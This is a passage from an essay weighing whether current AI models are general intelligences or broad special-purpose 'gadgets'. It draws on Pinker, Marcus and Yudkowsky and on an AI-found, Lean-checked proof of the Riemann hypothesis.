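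Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets is easier to test. Two of the gadgets he listed, the driver and the protein-folding predictor, now exist as specialised systems (Waymo's and AlphaFold), as he expected. But general language models have become very good translators, though nobody built them only for that. Nobody has an AI babysitter, and Aaronson said in September 2026 that he still unloads his own dishwasher. So far, single models have tended to combine only the jobs that consist of reading and writing.

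People use the same Claude models for mathematics, software and biology, which is evidence against the idea of one device per job. It is weaker evidence against Pinker's deeper claim that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, because a single network may contain many of them.

Marcus makes the best current case for calling even this a gadget. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, a triumph of special-purpose computing that didn't generalise to much else. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* had reported in September that a mathematician made the same comparison, but to show how historic the Navier–Stokes result was.

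The comparison only partly supports the case for narrowness. Lean and Mathlib are as specialised as Deep Blue was, but Claude isn't, and Lean could check the proof only after someone or something had found it. Finding it also took unusual breadth. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Andrew Gauthier had guessed that breadth would be needed in June 2022, when he wrote that he could picture an AI trained on mathematics as a whole, but not one trained only to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

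Yudkowsky and Marcus nearly agree on where the methods behind the proof will work, though they disagree about almost everything else here. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects them to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus thinks that this leaves out most of the economy. Yudkowsky replies in effect that it includes improving AI, which could then widen the range of tasks AI can do. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. If that lasts, Pinker will have been right that these systems are gadgets, though far broader ones than a translator or a driverless car.
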